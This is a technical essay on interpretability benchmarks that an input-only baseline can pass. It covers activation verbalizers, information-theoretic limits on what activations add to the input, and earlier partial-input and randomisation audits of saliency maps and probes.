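# Interpretability benchmarks that can be passed from the input alone

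## What an interpretability benchmark tests, and how the input can give the answer away

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from work that only observes a model's outputs. Interpretability methods produce descriptions of a model's inner workings, which can sound right but be wrong. Researchers therefore score the methods on benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers.

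On some of these benchmarks, a system with no access to the model's internals can match the interpretability method's score using only the text the model was processing and general knowledge. A method could therefore score high on such a benchmark either by reading the internals well or by picking up only the input.

### Basic terms

The target model is the model that a method tries to explain. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. Someone with black-box access to the model can only send prompts and read the replies, while white-box access adds the activations and the weights. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares black-box and white-box tools on models that keep a secret. One white-box tool, the logit lens, converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into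 a prediction of the next word. One black-box tool makes the model continue a text that begins "The secret is".

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Many early probes, from around 2016 to 2019, predicted linguistic properties such as a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence. An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to an output, often as a coloured overlay on an image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A good attribution map for such a model would mark the fingers.

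A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. The activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues is an example. An operator runs the target model on a prompt and copies activations from a middle layer. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a plain-English question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, the software rescales a copied activation vector to the length of the vector already there and adds the two. The oracle then writes its answer as any other chatbot would.

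### The claim behind a score

Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations of a network's components are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they discuss benchmarks as one way to check whole methods at once. Ideally, a benchmark checks a method against a ground truth about the network itself. Researchers can create this ground truth by compiling a simple program into the weights of a small model, so that the program is the correct explanation. Nobody has such a ground truth for a large language model trained on ordinary text. Many benchmarks for these models instead use a fact about the world or the input, which is easier to check, on the assumption that the model represents it too. This is reasonable, but it causes a problem because other systems can represent the same fact.

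Researchers usually cite a score on such a benchmark as evidence that a method reports something about this particular model that the input does not already reveal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information about a model privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting.

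Some claims about activations are more modest, such as the claim that a layer has kept certain information. A probe that recovers sentence length may legitimately show this, even though anyone can find the length by counting the words. It does not show that the model uses sentence length, because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Barez and colleagues also urge care about what follows from the mere presence of information in a network. The input-only problem arises when someone presents the score as evidence of what the model knows or has computed.

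### Four routes to "dollar"

A widely used test for verbalizers comes from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). Each item is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, currency, dollar), an example from Li and colleagues. The experimenters run the target model on a sentence that mentions the subject and copy the activation at the subject's last token, here "States". They then insert this activation into a new prompt, worded to draw out the relation, where the country's name would go. The item counts as correct if "dollar" appears within the first 20 tokens of the continuation.

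Suppose the verbalizer does output "dollar". It could have got there in any of these ways:

- The target model's computation. On processing "United States" the target retrieved the associated currency, the activation carries that association, and the verbalizer put it into words. Only in this case is the answer a report on the target's knowledge.
- The input text. The sentence may have mentioned a price in dollars before it came to the country, and the activation at "States" carries traces of the earlier words.
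- The verbalizer's own knowledge. The activation may yield no more than the name of the country. The verbalizer is a language model and knows what money Americans use.
- A lucky guess. Some relations have few possible answers, and a method that gets several attempts will hit the right one now and then.

The verbalizer usually combines the input text with its own knowledge. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. The verbalizer reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from the reconstruction, as any reader of that text could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of their method. The computation after the activation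 is inserted can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the activation stored the whole answer.

The Patchscopes evaluation gives a method many chances to be right by luck. The experimenters insert the activation at each layer of the receiving model in turn and count the item as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the object. If a relation has *k* equally likely answers and the method makes *n* independent guesses, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. With ten possible answers, one guess succeeds 10% of the time and ten guesses succeed about 65% of the time. The true advantage is smaller because outputs from neighbouring layers resemble one another. Li and colleagues still suspect that this effect explains some otherwise puzzling successes on questions about a person's favourite sport or board game, which have few likely answers.

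The scoring cannot separate the four routes, since each ends in the same word. Items that the target model gets wrong could separate them. If the target model had learned that Americans pay in pesos, a faithful verbalizer would output "peso", while a verbalizer working from the country's name would still output "dollar". The Patchscopes benchmark contains no such items, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the examples for which the target model, given the question as ordinary text, produced the right object within 20 tokens. The filter is reasonable, since it makes little sense to look inside a model for a fact it lacks. But it also guarantees that every item can be answered with only black-box access to the target model.

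The direct check is an input-only baseline, a system that attempts the benchmark with access to the target's input but not its internals. Li and colleagues ran one on questions of this kind, and it did about as well as the verbalizers or better. This result shows a problem with the benchmark. The verbalizers may have read the target's knowledge from its internals in every case, but their scores aren't evidence either way, because a system can match them using only the input.

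### A question about a planted fact

The input does not give the answer away when the answer exists only because somebody trained it into the target. Karvonen and colleagues use 20 models that play the word game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned each one to steer the user towards a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever stating it. The word appears in neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning text. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle only on activations from the original model, which had not yet been trained on any secret word. Even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt, combined with general knowledge, would therefore not help the oracle identify the word. A correct answer comes from the target's internals, or from a guess among a great many everyday nouns.

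This rules out the input and the verbalizer's own knowledge as sources of the answer, but the definition of privileged information also excludes anything available through black-box access. A Taboo model's task is to give hints about its secret word, so an auditor with no white-box access could collect a few hints and guess the word, or could have the model continue "The secret is". A benchmark therefore needs to show separately that the answer is missing from the input and that it can't be obtained by querying the model before a high score can count as evidence of privileged access.

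Researchers can also easily misjudge what the input contains. Another of the secret-keeping models receives its secret in the prompt, as an instruction written in base64. Karvonen and colleagues count this among the secrets that the prompt alone cannot give away, but base64 needs no key, so a baseline that received the full prompt and decoded it would have the instruction. The input can also reveal invented facts. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people and trained a target model on them. In one version of the data, the attributes match what the names suggest, so a reader can make a fair guess at a person's country of origin from the name alone. For this reason, they made a second version with the attributes shuffled.

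### Earlier cases in language and vision

Researchers in language processing and computer vision encountered a similar problem years before verbalizers existed. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. They fell into habits, such as using negation to write contradictions. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Negation was a good sign of a contradiction throughout the dataset.

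Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% with a neural network and also tested nine other inference datasets. Their hypothesis-only model clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets and did no better on the other four, so the hypothesis gives away the label because of how people built particular datasets, not because of the task itself. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers restricted to the hypothesis also do well on datasets written by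 language models.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested full systems, which received both sentences, on the items that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best system fell from 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set to 72.7% on these harder items. It had evidently benefited from the giveaway words but not relied on them alone. A strong partial-input baseline shows that a system could score well using only part of the input, but doesn't establish that a particular system did so.

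Visual question answering had the same problem. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a model given only the question scored 48% on a popular dataset, against 60% for the best model that also had the image. The people who wrote the questions had been looking at the pictures, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. For questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. To fix this, workers looked for a second, similar image for each question on which the answer was different, so that a system without the images had to get one of the two wrong. They found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, since a different answer is hard to find for questions like "What color is the banana?"

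Vision benchmarks still have this problem. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams. It attributes these scores to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible answer and questions that can be answered from world knowledge. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The models did markedly worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it was written as if the image were there. A low score on a partial-input baseline is therefore weak evidence that the questions need the missing part, because the score may only reflect a poor baseline.

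In all these cases the researchers withheld part of the input. The premise and the image hold information that background knowledge cannot reliably replace, so a careful enough dataset can push the blind system down to chance. An interpretability benchmark withholds the model instead. The baseline still has the entire input that the target received, and a competent reader can often work out from it what the target worked out. Rebalancing the labels or deleting telltale words does little to prevent this, since nobody could delete "United States" from a question about the United States. Each generation of language models also reads better than the last, so a benchmark that was safe against the text-only systems of 2024 may not be safe now. The pairing method of Goyal and colleagues can be adapted, however. They kept the question and varied the image, and an interpretability benchmark can keep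 the text and vary the model that reads it.

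## What internals can add to the input: the theory

A model's activations depend only on its input and its weights. If a benchmark uses the same weights for every question, the activations can differ only because the input does, so they hold no information about the answer that the input lacks. They can still help a reader who does not know the weights, lacks the computing power to repeat the model's computation, or sees only part of the text the model processed.

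### The data-processing inequality

The target's activations *h* depend on the input text *x* and the weights θ, so *h* = *f*(*x*, θ), where *f* is the network's computation. Any text the target has already sampled counts as part of *x*. With the weights fixed, this reduces to *h* = *f*(*x*).

Let *y* be the label to be predicted in a benchmark. Its entropy, H(*y*), measures how uncertain the label is, and ranges from zero when the label is certain to a maximum when all labels are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(*y* | *x*) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the input *x*. The mutual information I(*y*; *x*) = H(*y*) − H(*y* | *x*) is the average reduction in uncertainty from seeing *x*. The usual units are bits and nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

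Anyone who has the text and the fixed function *f* can compute the activations, given enough time. Seeing the activations as well therefore leaves their uncertainty where it was, so H(*y* | *x*, *h*) = H(*y* | *x*). Someone who has only the activations cannot do better than someone who has both, so H(*y* | *h*) ≥ H(*y* | *x*, *h*). Together these give H(*y* | *h*) ≥ H(*y* | *x*), which is the same as

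I(*y*; *h*) ≤ I(*y*; *x*).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about a label but cannot add any.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to probes for grammar. They studied BERT, an earlier language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and used probes to estimate the mutual information between these vectors and a label such as the word's part of speech. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. The sentence and its vectors then determine each other, so the inequality holds in both directions. It follows, without running a probe, that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that a perfect probe would give insight into the language but not into BERT's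 representations.

Their assumption now has a proof for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights, and that gradient descent does not create them. The researchers also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same initial vector. Coarse rounding can also give different prompts the same activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision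 or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from left to right. At each position, it runs the target on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate next token, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activation. SIPIT needs the target's weights and the activations at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activations determine the input, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Any verbalizer that receives a full layer of activations could therefore perform text inversion in principle, though a particular verbalizer may be bad at it.

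### Weights that the reader does not know

The inequality limits the information in the activations to what was in everything that produced them, including the weights. When the weights vary, the activations can hold more information than the text alone, but not more than the text and the weights together.

Suppose researchers invent a person called Tavel Rinn and list ten foods. They pick one food at random and train the target on biographies in which it is Rinn's favourite. They then run the target on the sentence "Tavel Rinn sat down to eat", copy the activations and ask a reader to name Rinn's favourite food. The sentence is the same whichever food they picked, so a reader who sees only the sentence is right 10% of the time and has an uncertainty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. But the target's weights depend on the food, so the same sentence can produce ten different sets of activations.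 A reader who also sees the activations and knows which go with which food is right 100% of the time and has no uncertainty left. I(*y*; *h* | *x*), the information that the activations add once the text is known, is therefore the full 2.3 nats.

Once the text is fixed, the activations depend only on the weights, so any information they add for an ideal reader is about the weights. How much they add depends on what the reader already knows about the weights. A verbalizer is often a copy of the target, as in the main experiments of Li and colleagues, so it has the same weights and computes the same activations when given the text. Such a copy doesn't need activations from outside to answer an ordinary factual question. It would need them if the researchers had trained Rinn's favourite food into the target but not into the copy.

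The 100% in the example is an upper limit, because training has to leave a trace of the food in the activations for that sentence and the reader has to detect it. An ideal reader has advance information about what the activations of all ten targets would look like, while a real verbalizer has to generalise from other models. A verbalizer can also fail to report information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes activation oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning. The targets were Taboo models, and the original oracle could recover the secret word from their activations. So a low score on a planted fact does not show that the activations lack the fact.

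Someone with black-box access could also ask the target what Rinn likes to eat. Whether information counts as privileged therefore depends on what the outside observer may do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this point about quantities that researchers can estimate from a model's behaviour. The model has privileged access to them relative to an observer who sees a single context, but not relative to one who may sample many of the model's choices. Barez and colleagues review experiments on whether models can describe their own internal states better than outsiders can, and conclude that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

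### Readers with limited computing power

The data-processing inequality is about ideal readers with unlimited computation, which real readers don't have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with intercepted messages in a public-key cipher. In standard information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. A real analyst can learn almost nothing from the encrypted text.

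Xu and colleagues define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor sees some evidence *r* and assigns a probability to each possible label. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct one. H_V(*y* | *r*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(*y*) is the lowest loss without the evidence. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

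I_V(*r* → *y*) = H_V(*y*) − H_V(*y* | *r*).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it.

For example, suppose the input is two independent coin flips, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. The flips together determine the label, so they carry one bit of ordinary information about it. But neither flip alone is correlated with the label, and a logistic regression on the two flips can do no better than assign 50% to each answer every time. The information usable by logistic regression is therefore zero. Now suppose a network computes "exactly one is heads" and stores the result as one number among its activations. A logistic regression on the activations can then get every case right, so the usable information is one bit. The network has done a computation that the logistic regression could not do, without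 adding any ordinary information about the label. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the same explanation of why a feature may hold more usable information than the raw input without violating the data-processing inequality.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number has the same mutual information with any grammatical label as BERT's vectors do, though nobody would call the two equally useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that the purpose of a probe is not to estimate mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues had already written that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and had urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously. Their experiments also show why the ideal theory doesn't describe actual probes. They compared BERT's vectors with those of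 fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because they determine the word. But the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT in several languages, including Turkish, where the gap was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues attributed these results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds limited data into its definition of information, and the resulting measure does not obey the data-processing inequality.

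The size of this advantage depends on the reader. A linear probe gains a lot from the target's computation because it can do so little computation itself. A verbalizer's input-only competitor is usually a large language model, which can do most of the same computation from the text. In terms of usable information, such a reader has little need for the activations unless the target is more capable or processing the text again would take too much compute.

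### What activations add to a baseline

The simplest way to compare activations with a baseline is to train one probe on each and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference can be negative even when the activations add information to the baseline. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that sees only the word does well. If the activations encode the part of speech only for the ambiguous cases, a probe on them alone does worse, although they hold exactly the information that the word lacks.

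Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. With *B* for the baseline and Perf for a probe's performance, the measure is

Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0]).

The first probe receives the baseline and the activations. The second receives the baseline and a row of zeros, which keeps the input the same size. If Perf is the negative of the average loss, the difference in Perf between them estimates conditional V-information, H_V(*y* | *B*) − H_V(*y* | *B*, *h*). This is the information about the label that the activations add to what the probe can already get from the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the word alone gives the right answer for 90% of tokens, the activations alone for 20%, and the two together for 100%. Subtracting the word's score from the activations' score gives −70 points, while conditional probing gives +10.

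The choice of measure changed what Hewitt and colleagues found when they probed ELMo, a language model with two layers above its fixed word vectors. The simple subtraction put the part-of-speech information at 0.20 bits in the first of these layers and 0.16 in the second, while the conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline came from the second layer retaining less information about the word's identity, which the baseline could supply anyway. In RoBERTa, a deeper model, part-of-speech information not available from the word alone also lasted into later layers than the simple subtraction had suggested.

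Hewitt and colleagues used single words as the baseline, but the method extends to the target's whole input. One reader would get the text and the activations, and another would get the text and a blank. If the first reader did better, that would show that the activations helped this kind of reader, but not that they supplied information about the weights. They might only have saved the reader some work. Giving the target a fact that no reader could work out from the text, such as Rinn's favourite food, rules out this explanation. Control tasks, which train a probe on arbitrary labels, address the separate worry that the probe has learned the task by itself.

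### Readers who see only part of the context

The word "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". The word alone doesn't reveal which role it has, but the vector that BERT computes for it can, because that vector depends on the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues, who give this example, call the vector's advantage over the bare word the gain. They prove that for perfect probes the gain equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. When they compared BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages, the gain for parts of speech was positive in only five and was at most about 9% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, it was positive in all eleven and highest in English, at about 12%.

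An activation in a decoder-only model can reflect every token up to its position, but none after it. A baseline therefore needs all the text up to that position, including any system prompt and any reasoning the model has written so far. If the baseline receives only the final sentence, the activations may do better simply because they reflect more text.

The method under test can have too little context as well. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The baseline, Qwen3-8B reading the full text, beat the oracle at one token, matched it at about 20 and lost to it at 50. Because the result depends on the window length, they recommend trying several. Missing context can't explain the baseline's loss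 at 50 tokens, since it had the full text. But the oracle had been fine-tuned to answer questions of this kind, which may account for some of the margin.

### How information limits accuracy

Benchmarks mostly report accuracy, not nats. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a result that connects the two. It concerns an evaluator who has to predict a target model's yes-or-no output *y* on a new input *x*. The evaluator has a transcript *d* of earlier questions and answers and an explanation *e* that the model gave of its own behaviour. An interpretability tool then supplies an extra signal *w*. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with given evidence. Their Proposition 2.1 states that

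0 ≤ Acc*(*d*, *e*, *w*) − Acc*(*d*, *e*) ≤ √(½ I(*y*; *w* | *d*, *e*, *x*)),

with the information measured in nats. The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can always ignore the tool.

The upper limit can be derived from *p*, the probability of a "yes" given the transcript, the explanation and the new input. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. The tool's signal changes *p* to *p*′, and average accuracy can't rise by more than the average distance between the two. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence over all possible signals is the conditional mutual information. Because the square root is concave, taking the average inside it can only raise the limit, so the gain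 in accuracy is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

The proposition implies that an ideal evaluator auditing a model gains nothing from the tool if the transcript and the explanation already contain everything the tool reveals about the output, because the conditional information is then zero. Zhong and colleagues call the danger of overlooking this the elicitation confounder, since an apparent gain from inspecting the internals may be one the evaluator could have had by questioning the model. Their experiment varied how honestly models explained themselves.

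The formula also implies that a gain of *g* in the best achievable accuracy needs at least 2*g*² nats. The best tools in their experiment had an advantage of about 4 points, and a gain of that size needs at least 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 nats. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to 0.693 nats, so less than half a percent of that maximum may be enough.

A tool that supplies 0.0032 nats may raise accuracy by less than 4 points, or not at all. Suppose the evaluator already knows that the answer is "yes" with probability 90%. The tool gives one of two equally common signals, after which the probability is either 80% or 100%. This is about 0.075 nats of information, for which the formula would allow a gain of up to 19 points. The signals change how confident the evaluator should be, but "yes" is still the better guess after either one, so accuracy stays at 90%.

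The formula also ignores the limits of actual readers. It compares the best possible predictions with and without the tool, and a language model may fall well short of either. A tool that adds no information in the ordinary sense can still raise the model's score by doing a calculation for it, as decryption does for the analyst. A confusing tool can lower the score, even though an ideal reader would ignore it. A measured gain of 4 points therefore does not by itself show that the tool supplied 0.0032 nats of new information.

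### What a passed baseline proves

If an input-only baseline can match a verbalizer's score, the score does not support the claim that the verbalizer reported privileged information. The verbalizer may still have used the activations. One that receives no text must get the subject of the question from another source, most obviously the activations. Li and colleagues distinguish between the information a target model removes from its input and the information it adds. They argue that benchmarks that an input-only baseline can pass can show whether information about the input survived the target's processing, but not whether the target added knowledge of its own. They still regard verbalization as a promising tool that needs controlled tests.

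Activations may add information to the text even when a verbalizer and a text reader score equally. If each answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, they may have got the same 60 right, or they may overlap on as few as 20. With an overlap of 20, every question is answered correctly by at least one of them, and a reader with both sources might do much better than either. Comparing their answers question by question would reveal the difference, as would conditional probing with the text as the baseline.

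An interpretability method may beat an input-only baseline only because the baseline had a worse prompt, less training on the question format or less of the context. Researchers who want to attribute the advantage to the target model's weights need to rule out these explanations, or use a label that no reader could infer from the text.

Bauer and colleagues trained a version of their activation oracle that received no activations, only the text up to the same point. Because this text-only version was the same model as the target, it could in principle compute the same activations itself. It performed similarly to the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They argue that if a text-only version matched the oracle on all tasks, the oracle would be no more useful than that version for monitoring a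 model's work for signs of trouble. The oracle could still help interpretability researchers determine whether a specific activation contains some piece of information.

This defence is sound as long as "contains" refers to usable information. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the last activation almost surely determines the whole prompt, so for an ideal reader it contains everything in the text, and asking what it contains is trivial. The question is meaningful for a particular verbalizer, and the answer may differ between layers and between tokens. Researchers can investigate it by swapping in activations from other places and checking whether the verbalizer's reply changes. If the reply stays the same whatever the activation, it probably came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

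Bauer and colleagues also mention auditing different models as a use that would remain. Two versions of a model can be trained on different biographies and then given the same sentence about Tavel Rinn. A text reader has to give the same answer for both, while an oracle that reads their activations could tell them apart.

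## Earlier audits: attribution maps, probes, graph explanations and simulation tests

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers audited four older families of interpretability methods by comparing them with substitutes that used no information from the trained model. The substitutes included an edge detector, a network with random weights and a rule about distances in a graph. Several did about as well as the methods under test. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran similar audits on sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into separate concepts.

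### Attribution maps and edge detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared attribution maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. The edge detector needs no training and doesn't use the classifier, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

They then ran two tests of whether the maps depend on the model. In the first, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones in stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the map after each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. They gave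 the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop also computes a gradient, but discards negative values as it moves back through the network, which gives a crisper picture. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, its Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

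With methods that multiply the gradient by the image, such as integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the values had become random and their rank correlation with the original map had dropped to about zero. The outline remains because the multiplication copies the image into the map. If a pixel's value is zero, for instance, the product is zero whatever the network computes.

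Adebayo and colleagues also showed how edges can appear in an attribution map without any learning. In a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Uniform areas all produce the same pattern of active units and an edge produces a different one, so the edge shows up in the map. They cite earlier theoretical work finding that Guided Backprop seems to recover part of the input image, which is close to text inversion by a verbalizer.

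### Removing the important pixels

A map that depends on the model may still mark the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested for this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The experimenters replace the top-ranked share, say 90%, with the average colour, train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A better ranking should make the accuracy fall further. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter.

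The retraining greatly affects the measured accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the unaltered network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%, which would suggest that a random ranking had found nearly all the important pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the original drop had come from showing the network a kind of picture it had not trained on.

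| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90% and retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| VarGrad applied to gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random guessing and worse than the edge filter. Results on datasets of birds and food were similar, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The methods did badly partly because they ranked pixels with strongly negative values, which count against the predicted class, at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, so that only size counted, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

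VarGrad did far better. It adds random noise to the image 15 times, computes a map each time and ranks pixels by how much their values vary. Hooker and colleagues observed that removing the top-ranked pixels tends to remove whole objects, but they did not know why VarGrad works so well.

ROAR is better at exposing a bad ranking than at confirming a good one. It measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network the map is meant to explain, so a large drop mainly shows that the removed pixels were informative about the label. Hooker and colleagues think the original network very likely used those pixels, but a program that outlines the main object in a photograph might also do well on the test without using any information about the network. Accuracy may also hold up until the last copy of some redundant information is gone, so Hooker and colleagues measured it at several levels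 of removal.

### The dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that when a map changes little after the network is randomised, the task may be the cause. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains only one digit, and a correct map for the trained network highlights it. A random network may well respond to the digit too, in which case a correct method will produce similar maps for both networks. They suspected a similar effect in ImageNet, where the object tends to be alone and in the centre.

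They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, they paired a small photograph from a group of classes that included espresso with a photograph from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the other. When an espresso was paired with a baboon, Guided Backprop's map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to images of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On the same image, the map highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

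So Guided Backprop does depend on the model in some cases. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map used for debugging must depend on the model. They object that the case against Guided Backprop came from unsuitable tasks, and that on suitable ones the test is too weak to tell methods apart, since the plain gradient also passes. They tried only these two methods and presented the results mostly as example pictures. Their finding also does not justify relying on a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph. If a random network gives the same map for that photograph, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned, whichever of the two explanations is right. The image with a digit and a shape is more informative, because the correct map depends on which network is being explained.

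The randomisation tests have remained in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to an image-classification transformer. Randomising all of the transformer's blocks changed the maps considerably.

### Probes on untrained networks and random labels

For probes, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used an untrained network as the substitute. The networks were LSTMs, which were common in language processing before transformers. Zhang and Bowman trained one probe on each LSTM's activations to label words with their part of speech, and another to assign supertags, which describe a word's grammatical role in detail and have 1,327 possible values. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences,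 the probes on an untrained LSTM scored only 3 percentage points below those on the best trained LSTM for parts of speech and 8 points below for supertags.

The untrained LSTM had learned no grammar, but Zhang and Bowman suspected that its activations preserved the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples could memorise which tags go with which word combinations. Two further results supported this. When they gave the probes only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained LSTM scored lower than every trained one, and lower than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. When they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, the untrained LSTM did better than any trained one. They concluded that the trained networks had learned something about grammar, though the probes' accuracy with plentiful data had largely hidden this.

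Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their control task for parts of speech gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

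selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

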